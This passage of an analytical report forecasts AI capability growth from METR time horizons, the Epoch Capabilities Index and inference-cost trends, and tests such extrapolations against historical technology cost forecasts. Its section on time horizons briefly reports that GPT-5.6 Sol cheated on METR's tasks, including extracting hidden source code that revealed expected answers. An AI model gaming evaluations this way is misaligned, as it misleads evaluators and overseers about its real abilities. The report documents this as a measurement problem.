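| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
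| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons and don't always rise with them. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is 70 minutes, compared with 66 for GPT-5.2. People who need reliable work would therefore have seen hardly any progress between those two models.

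METR then ran out of long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

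The next model caused a different problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours).
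- Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these measurements robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of how to treat cheating changes the result by about 18 months of progress.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It includes tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

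### Competing doubling times

METR has published several doubling times, which mostly differ in the period they cover:

| Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4x |
| 2019 to 2025, old and new tasks combined | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10x |

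The 89-day figure for the period since 2024 comes from METR's new set of tasks, and the old set gave 109 days. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two early GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but says they probably measure a slightly different trend.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which could explain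 part of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

It can't explain all of it, because growth stayed fast afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon went from one hour to 12 in about a year, a doubling every 100 days or so. If Astra's working week is 40 hours, the seven months after that imply a doubling time of about four months. (These are comparisons between single models, partly on different tasks, so they serve only as a rough check.)

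*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January data, puts growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly shifting computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts, and that this share can't keep multiplying once it is a sizable fraction of the total. METR's November update doesn't show such a slowdown, but there is still a year left for the prediction to come true.

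### How much the analysis can move a horizon

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected its regression by removing a penalty on steep curves, which had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). The value of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes it.

METR's explanation of the error also shows that the fitted curve can give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The curve no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply.

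The choice of tasks matters even more. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowers the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removes five public machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set were between one and four hours long, the range that the best models passed through in 2025. With so few tasks, a company could move its model well up the chart by making progress on two or three kinds of problem.

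The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about 3x of a task's true length. The longest estimates are therefore likely to be too high, and correcting for this might lower the leading 50% horizons by around 30%. Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because successful times alone underestimate the length of a task that some people fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that including these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

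Every variation ErnestScribbler tried changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had misjudged long tasks more than short ones. This could have happened because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test that.

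### A date for a month of human work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a 50% horizon of one month of human work, which they count as 167 working hours. In March 2025, their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They added that the faster pace since 2024 would move the estimate to 2027, or possibly late 2026.

We can redo the calculation from newer starting points. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over 15 months, which gives a date of May 2027. The table shows this and four similar calculations. The starting points and doubling times come from measurements, but the dates are only calculated from them.

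| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 3.8 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 3.8 | 4 months | May 2027 |
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 3.8 | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| About 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, May 2026 | 5.8 | 4 months | April 2028 |

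At the recent pace, the 50% horizon would reach a month in the first half of 2027, and the 80% horizon would reach it about a year later. For software, OpenAI's expectation that models would "soon" handle tasks lasting days or weeks seems to have been reasonable, since they reached about a week within a year of its post.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons rely on one organisation's tasks, whereas Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

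In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The ECI therefore supports METR's finding that progress sped up around 2024, but among released models it shows little further change in pace since then.

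METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, also used results from unreleased models and gives a different picture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, on the benchmark index that Anthropic uses (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi's newsletter commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes this as a doubling of progress on the ECI. It concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

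If Anthropic's unreleased models are as strong as METR reports, forecasts based on public models start too low and may assume too slow a rate of progress. However, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check.

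As with task length, nobody knows which ECI score corresponds to a discovery. Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that there is no measure of AI capability on which every extra point is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Fithian's result for short tasks is a concrete case of this problem. Claiming that progress has doubled requires such a measure. Researchers can still rank models without one, but statements about acceleration are harder to defend.

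### Projections for research itself

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* extrapolated scores on tests that resemble work in several sciences. If those trends hold, AI in 2030 would write complex scientific software from plain-language instructions, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology. Results on METR's week-long programming tasks suggest that AI may be able to write such software before 2030, although few of the tasks involve scientific software.

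This method starts closer to science than METR's does, but a benchmark stops being informative once models approach full marks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release. A projection can therefore predict when AI will pass the test, but any forecast of progress after that date is guesswork.

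In a paper published on 28 September 2026, a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark tentatively extrapolated that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months.

METR's figures give similar dates. If "months" means three months, or about 500 working hours, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the 50% horizon reaches that length in late 2027 and the 80% horizon in October 2028. Mid-2028 falls between these dates. However, the agreement concerns only the length of the work, and the calculation assumes that METR's results for software tasks also apply to research tasks.

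### From long tasks to discoveries

Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the task length for their forecast partly because of an argument by Richard Ngo, a writer on AI. Ngo defines a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task, and writes that such a system would necessarily be better than people at making new scientific discoveries. This is the clearest link anyone has offered between task length and scientific discovery. But Ngo's definition covers all kinds of tasks, whereas Kwa and colleagues note that their forecast is about software. A system could therefore reach the one-month mark of 167 hours on METR's chart and still fall well short of Ngo's definition.

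METR's tasks also differ from most research in that each has clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. A scientist often has to decide which question is worth asking, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score the attempts, so companies can train models on problems like METR's much more easily than on choosing a research direction.

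METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but the first is relevant to discovery because designing a good test is similar to designing a good experiment.

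Performance might still improve quickly from a low base. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their scores there rose at a similar rate. If that holds for research, discoveries would come later than the software dates but would not be delayed indefinitely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other fields. According to a later note by one of the original authors (METR, 2026), horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At four months per doubling, horizons would take about two years to grow by that much.

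METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the problem, so a month-long horizon means a month of work for a newcomer. On a few of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held in research, a month-long horizon would correspond to between 9 and 33 hours of work by someone who knows the problem well. Many small results take an expert a week, but major discoveries usually take longer.

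Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons already greatly overstate how long a research task AI can handle in practice. He relies on figures from inside OpenAI and Google, including an 80% horizon at OpenAI that grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

In some fields, though, a low success rate may be enough. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6, extended far beyond METR's longest task, gives about a 17% chance of success on a month-long task. A mathematician could run the model ten times on a problem and keep any proof that a computer verifies. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 85%. They usually aren't, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, and each attempt costs money. Repeated attempts are less practical in biology, where testing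 each wrong answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

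## What the hardest tasks cost when they first become possible

The first cost of a result is the price of getting it from the first model able to produce it, and the later cost is the price once cheaper models can produce it too. Nobody can measure how fast the price of a task falls until some model can do it, so all the steep price declines that Epoch AI and others have measured are declines in later cost. A new discovery will probably need the newest model working for a long time, so whoever makes it will pay the first cost.

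A new model can improve on an old one by getting the same scores for less money, or by getting scores that the old model could hardly have reached at any price. In a July 2026 note, METR sees some reason to think that new models make the most difference at high levels of spending, in which case prices alone would not fully measure ability. It cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between generations came mainly from doing more tasks, more reliably, and less from doing them efficiently.

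Even a forecaster who knows exactly how fast the price of a result will fall can't use that rate to predict when AI will first produce it. Suppose a result first becomes possible today for $50,000 and then gets 10x cheaper each year. Extended backwards, the trend implies a price of $500,000 a year ago and $5 million two years ago, but no model could have produced the result then at any price.

Cheaper inference does, however, bring a discovery forward if a current model could already make it, but only with more computing than anyone will pay for. METR mentions a possible example, the Erdős unit-distance problem, which is an old question in geometry. OpenAI has reported how a model's chance of solving this problem changes with the amount of computing it uses.

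### Ord's argument about longer outputs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that the best AI performance costs more and more when it first becomes possible. He starts by noting that since late 2024 companies have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which produce much longer outputs.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the benefit of the training from that of the longer outputs. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. He estimated how much better the new model did with the same number of tokens, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer outputs.

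| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer outputs (points) | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the new model's reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so each use cost up to 30 times as much. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer outputs with every question. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Ord says outsiders lack the data to repeat it properly for later generations.

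Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that training models harder is a poor substitute for letting them write more. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100x as much computing at inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100x as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

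Scores on both charts rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing. Each tenfold increase in inference computing adds about 30 points, but the same increase in training computing adds only about 16. Raising the score from 20% to 80% by training alone would therefore take about a 10,000x increase, compared with 100x for inference. Ord finds a similar slope in OpenAI's training chart for o3, where a 10,000x increase took the score from about 26% to 88%.

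Reinforcement learning was still worthwhile because companies began with little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

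In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out. The following month, in the preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he allowed for "another jump or two". After that, he argues, companies would have to rely mostly on longer outputs, which customers would have to pay for.

The leading models kept improving at about the same pace for a year after GPT-5. This is weak evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't help much in judging Ord's main claim, because capability scores don't include the cost of each answer.

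### What an hour of work costs near a model's limit

If Ord is right, long tasks should be especially expensive for the models that can only just do them. Ord checked this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), using a METR chart that plots the time horizon of several AI agents against the money spent on each task. He divided the cost of a task by the number of hours a skilled person would need for it. This gives an hourly rate to compare with a human wage, which is about $120 an hour for the software engineers on the chart.

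| Agent | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350, on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13, on tasks of 45 minutes | $120, on tasks of 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |

The figures for o3 and Grok 4 on easier tasks are their lowest hourly rates at any task length. Near each agent's limit, the hourly rate is about 9 times the rate on easier tasks for o3 and GPT-5, and more than 30 times for Grok 4. GPT-5 cost about $10 in total for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

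An agent working at its 50% time horizon also fails half the time. To account for these failures, METR's note includes a measure from Erol and colleagues that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If attempts are independent and successes are easy to recognise, a correct result on GPT-5's two-hour tasks would cost about $480 on average, twice what a person would charge.

METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. If so, GPT-5 and o3 would be well below the human rate. But a wrong price shifts a model's whole cost curve by the same factor, so it wouldn't change how steeply the cost climbs near the model's limit. The steep climb is therefore the most reliable part of his analysis.

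Ord's evidence that hourly costs are rising from one generation of models to the next is weaker. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, but he calls the correlation weak when each agent is measured at its lowest hourly cost, and he did not plot costs against release dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had the same lowest hourly cost as Grok 4, released in July 2025.

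### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's Denain accepts that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by helping models use longer outputs, and that whoever runs such a task has to pay for them. Denain disagrees with Ord about how long the expense lasts. Ord's hourly analysis included only models that were among the best available when they came out, so he couldn't use them to measure how much cheaper the same tasks became later.

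Denain's example comes from FrontierMath, where o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about 3. A 3x fall in eight months is about 5x a year, at the bottom of the 5x to 10x range that Denain gives as a very rough general trend.

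Denain also lists reasons the fall might slow. Models below some size probably can't be capable agents, however well their developers train them, and small models trained to copy large ones seem more brittle.

A newer example comes from OpenAI's price list of July 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model from eleven weeks earlier. Luna costs a fifth as much per token. It did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both, and worse on 14. So within three months, some of the flagship's work could be done for much less money, but a scientist whose problem resembled the other 14 benchmarks might still have needed the flagship.

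Ord had already written that users would have to wait for the cost of new abilities to come down, so the two positions are closer than they look. If o3's rate of $350 an hour at its limit is accurate, it would fall to the human rate of $120 in about eight months at a 5x annual decline, and in less than six months at 10x. That delay matters to a business that wants to replace paid work, but it is short compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts of discovery.

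Denain's second objection is that the 10,000x figure rests on limited data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. His preprint partly answers this objection with a version of the charts that has relative numbers on those axes, which confirm that both charts cover a factor of about 100 in compute. The preprint still relies on a few curves from one company.

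The choice of training method may matter more. Denain points to a study in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. The whole difference between 10,000x and 100x comes from a slope that is half as steep, so doubling the slope at OpenAI's scale would remove the difference. Denain says the study used far less computing than o1 or o3. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the result holds at larger scale. Although the 10,000x figure describes OpenAI's early reasoning models fairly well, it is a poor basis for predicting what training can do in 2028.

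### Longer tasks or more spending per hour

Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why the bill for running a model can rise. The model may be doing a bigger task, or it may need more compute for each hour of human work it replaces.

Suppose an agent costs $1 for each hour a task would take a human engineer. A two-hour task then costs $2 and a 20-hour task costs $20, still far less than an engineer would cost. At a constant hourly cost, progress can continue for as long as models can handle longer tasks. If the 20-hour task instead costs $2,400, the agent costs as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour, and any further increase in its hourly cost would make it more expensive than the engineer.

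Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was the sustainable kind, except for some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more on computing relative to the cost of human work. He says his charts use invented data, so they explain the distinction but don't show which kind of growth was more common.

Discovery also differs from the office work these comparisons are designed for. An employer has little reason to pay more for an agent's work than a person would charge for the same job. But if no person has solved a problem, there is no wage to compare with, and a laboratory may be willing to pay several times the cost of an expert's time.

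For some research, one can estimate the cost of human work. METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, participants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

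METR uses such estimates to find an agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. In plots of score against spending, METR generally draws agents' curves flattening sooner than people's, because on most tasks today agents do better with small budgets and people do better with large ones. If the same is true of research, cheap inference will help first with projects that need many small improvements, while problems that take years of sustained work would remain expensive for longer.

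### The bill for running benchmarks

Benchmarks offer a way to test Greenblatt's distinction because their questions stay the same from one model to the next. If the best model costs more to run on those questions than earlier best models did, the same amount of human work must be costing more.

In the March 2026 version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 4.7x to 11.7x a year, depending on the benchmark, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3x to 18x a year. Both can happen because a slightly better score can take so much more inference that the total cost rises despite the fall in price.

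The paper also reports the cost of running the benchmarks on all the models in its data, whether or not they set a record. This cost rose on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost stayed roughly level, although a single run of some models cost thousands of dollars. The paper's most extreme example is from the ARC-AGI puzzles, on which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting.

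This supports Ord's view that the best performance tends to become more expensive. But the trend for GPQA Diamond is based on only seven record-setting models, and each of the other trends on five. The GPQA and AIME problems are also short, and a large increase in a very small cost may not matter. The range of 3x to 18x should not be treated as a forecast of what month-long research projects will cost.

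Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much progress came from extra spending, using the models that offered the best score for their price. When they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast. The same adjustment slowed progress by only about 15% on AIME, and by about 20% on SWE-bench Verified, with much more uncertainty.

The AIME result doesn't necessarily contradict Ord's finding that 92% of the gain on similar problems came from longer outputs, because the two measure different things. Ord compared a reasoning model with its presumed starting point, before anyone had time to make the reasoning cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues followed many models for over a year and a half. During that period, a model costing $0.10 to run on AIME could match the performance of a $1.00 model from about three months earlier. Longer outputs may have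 made the first jump possible, after which much cheaper models quickly caught up.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026) tests reasoning about analog circuits and includes results for models released as late as autumn 2026. All 150 answers together cost less than $3 for a score of about 88% and around $8 for about 95%. The last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20, about eight times as much per point as the previous seven. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the top score, writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token.

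The cost of reaching a given score on this test has fallen sharply, mainly because cheaper models can now answer questions that once needed expensive ones. But the typical cost of a fully correct answer to a given question has risen, because answer length has grown faster than token prices have fallen. Nearly two-thirds of the questions now cost about a cent each to answer reliably, so extra money helps only with the hardest third. These questions are the most like research, though they still have known answers.

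### A result that costs $50,000

Denain imagines an AI that can first copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. The same sum is a reasonable example for research. A month of human work, 167 hours, costs about $20,000 at $120 an hour and $58,000 at o3's highest rate in Ord's analysis. (No model in that analysis could do a month-long task, so this only shows the scale of the cost.)

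If the result costs $50,000 today, these are its later costs at three constant rates:

| Annual factor | After one year | After two years | Time until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | $10,000 | $2,000 | 29 months |
| 10x | $5,000 | $500 | 20 months |
| 13x | $3,846 | $296 | 18 months |

The fastest rate is Emberson and Roodman's average, and the other two are the ends of Denain's range. After two years, the cost at the slowest rate is almost seven times the cost at the fastest, but at all three rates it has fallen from the size of a sizeable grant to an amount a single researcher could afford.

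The figures in the table hold only if $50,000 buys a correct result. If it buys one attempt with a 10% chance of success, the expected cost of a correct result is $500,000, plus the cost of checking the failures. A model that succeeds half the time would lower this to $100,000 at the same price per attempt. For the hardest tasks models can do, higher reliability may therefore reduce the cost more than cheaper tokens.

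These later costs don't apply to the next, harder result. Suppose the initial cost of the hardest feasible result rises 3x a year, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmarks. A laboratory that always wants the newest result would pay $50,000 this year, $150,000 next year and $450,000 the year after. By then, if the cost of a given result falls 10x a year, this year's result would cost $500.

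Large companies could easily afford all three, so the date of a first discovery would depend on when a model becomes capable of it. The price would mostly determine how many attempts these companies make and who else can afford to do the same. They are also becoming able to make more attempts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6x, and that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

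## How wrong such extrapolations tend to be

Every date calculated so far assumes that a trend continues at a steady rate. Researchers can test that assumption on older technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened.

### Forecasts of older technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting rules against the past costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using yearly records 10 to 39 years long. Two well-known rules were the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant factor each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles.

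Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They did about equally well because the cumulative production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially, and when production doubles at regular intervals, both rules predict the same steady decline in cost. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A rule that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

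Lafond and colleagues found, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), that Wright's law and Moore's law usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is not much reassurance. Their forecasts for AI would differ if its use stopped growing exponentially, because only Wright's law would then predict a slower fall in price. The historical data include few such cases.

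Forecasts based on decades of data can still have wide error ranges. Nagy and colleagues used solar electricity costs from 1977 to 2009 to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of these errors. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

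y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the cost one year, the next forecast starts from the higher cost rather than returning to the old trend line.

The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, and then extends that rate τ years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is:

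(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the wrong rate, and it is the larger of the two whenever the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. The fraction in front allows for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate K as well. Taking square roots gives the typical error in multiples of one year's noise:

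| Yearly changes in the record | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | infinite | infinite |
| 4 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved significantly. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be mainly because the shocks are correlated, so years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. A version of the model that allows for this correlation matched the errors well.

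Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias towards overestimating or underestimating progress. Forecasts further ahead tended to overestimate it, although there was much less data to test them.

These results probably make extrapolation look a little more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because the full record showed no significant improvement. A forecaster in the early years of such a technology wouldn't have known to leave it out.

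### What three years of AI prices can support

Emberson and Roodman estimate from about three years of data that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13x a year. With m = 3, the formula divides by zero, because three changes give such a poor estimate of K that the ratio of the error to the estimated noise is occasionally enormous, which makes its expected square infinite. This doesn't make every forecast from three years of data worthless.

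More frequent data would solve only part of the problem. Twelve quarterly changes give a better estimate of the noise than three yearly ones. But the average change depends only on the first and last prices, so improving the estimate of the rate requires a longer record, not more measurements between the same two dates.

To get a usable range, one can borrow a value of K from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.51 × |μ|^0.72. A 13x annual fall is a μ of −2.56, which gives a K of about 1. (This goes far beyond their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, had a μ of −0.84. Their alternative straight-line fit would give a K of almost 2.)

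If K is 1, the standard error two years ahead is √(2 + 4/3), or 1.83 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 6. The central forecast is a 169-fold fall in cost, and one standard error either side of it gives a range from 27-fold to about 1,050-fold. About a third of outcomes should fall outside that range.

The dates are less uncertain than the costs because the price falls so fast. A 169-fold fall takes 24 months in the central forecast, about 37 at the slow end of the range and about 18 at the fast end. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the cost of a result in 2028 and still be roughly right about the year a laboratory could afford it. Farmer and Lafond didn't test measures of capability, so it is only a guess that time horizons behave the way costs do.

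### Four ways an AI trend can mislead

An extrapolation depends on the start date chosen for the trend. METR's doubling time for the 50% time horizon is 131 days when the trend starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024. Over five doublings, the difference adds up to about seven months.

Farmer and Lafond's results favor long records, since their forecast errors shrank as they used more yearly changes, from 4 up to 16. But for time horizons, the long record would have done badly. METR based its original doubling time of 207 days on models since 2019. A forecaster who applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have expected a little over three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and the lower end of its 95% interval was above five. The shorter trend predicted better here, but in early 2025 only about a year of data supported it.

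Progress can also level off. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling L grows at the rate r × (1 − y/L), where r is the initial growth rate and y is the present level. At a tenth of the ceiling, its growth rate is still 90% of r, so with noisy data it looks like an exponential. The growth rate doesn't halve until the curve is halfway to the ceiling, and by then an exponential forecast may already be badly wrong.

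DNA sequencing shows how large the error can get. Farmer and Lafond's thirteen yearly prices, which start in 2001, fell at an average rate of 2.3x a year. Continued for another twelve years, that rate would have produced a 24,000-fold fall. But Emberson and Roodman's comparison of technologies puts the average for 2001 to 2025 at only 1.84x a year, which implies roughly a 100-fold fall over those later years. (The two series may not match exactly, so this is a rough calculation.)

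On the other hand, a pause in falling prices may be temporary. Zhu's price index for AI was flat in the first half of 2026, which could be a pause or a plateau. Solar costs had been rising when Nagy and colleagues made their forecast, and they note that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. Farmer and Lafond's data, which run to 2013, still show solar modules getting about 10% cheaper a year on average since 1980.

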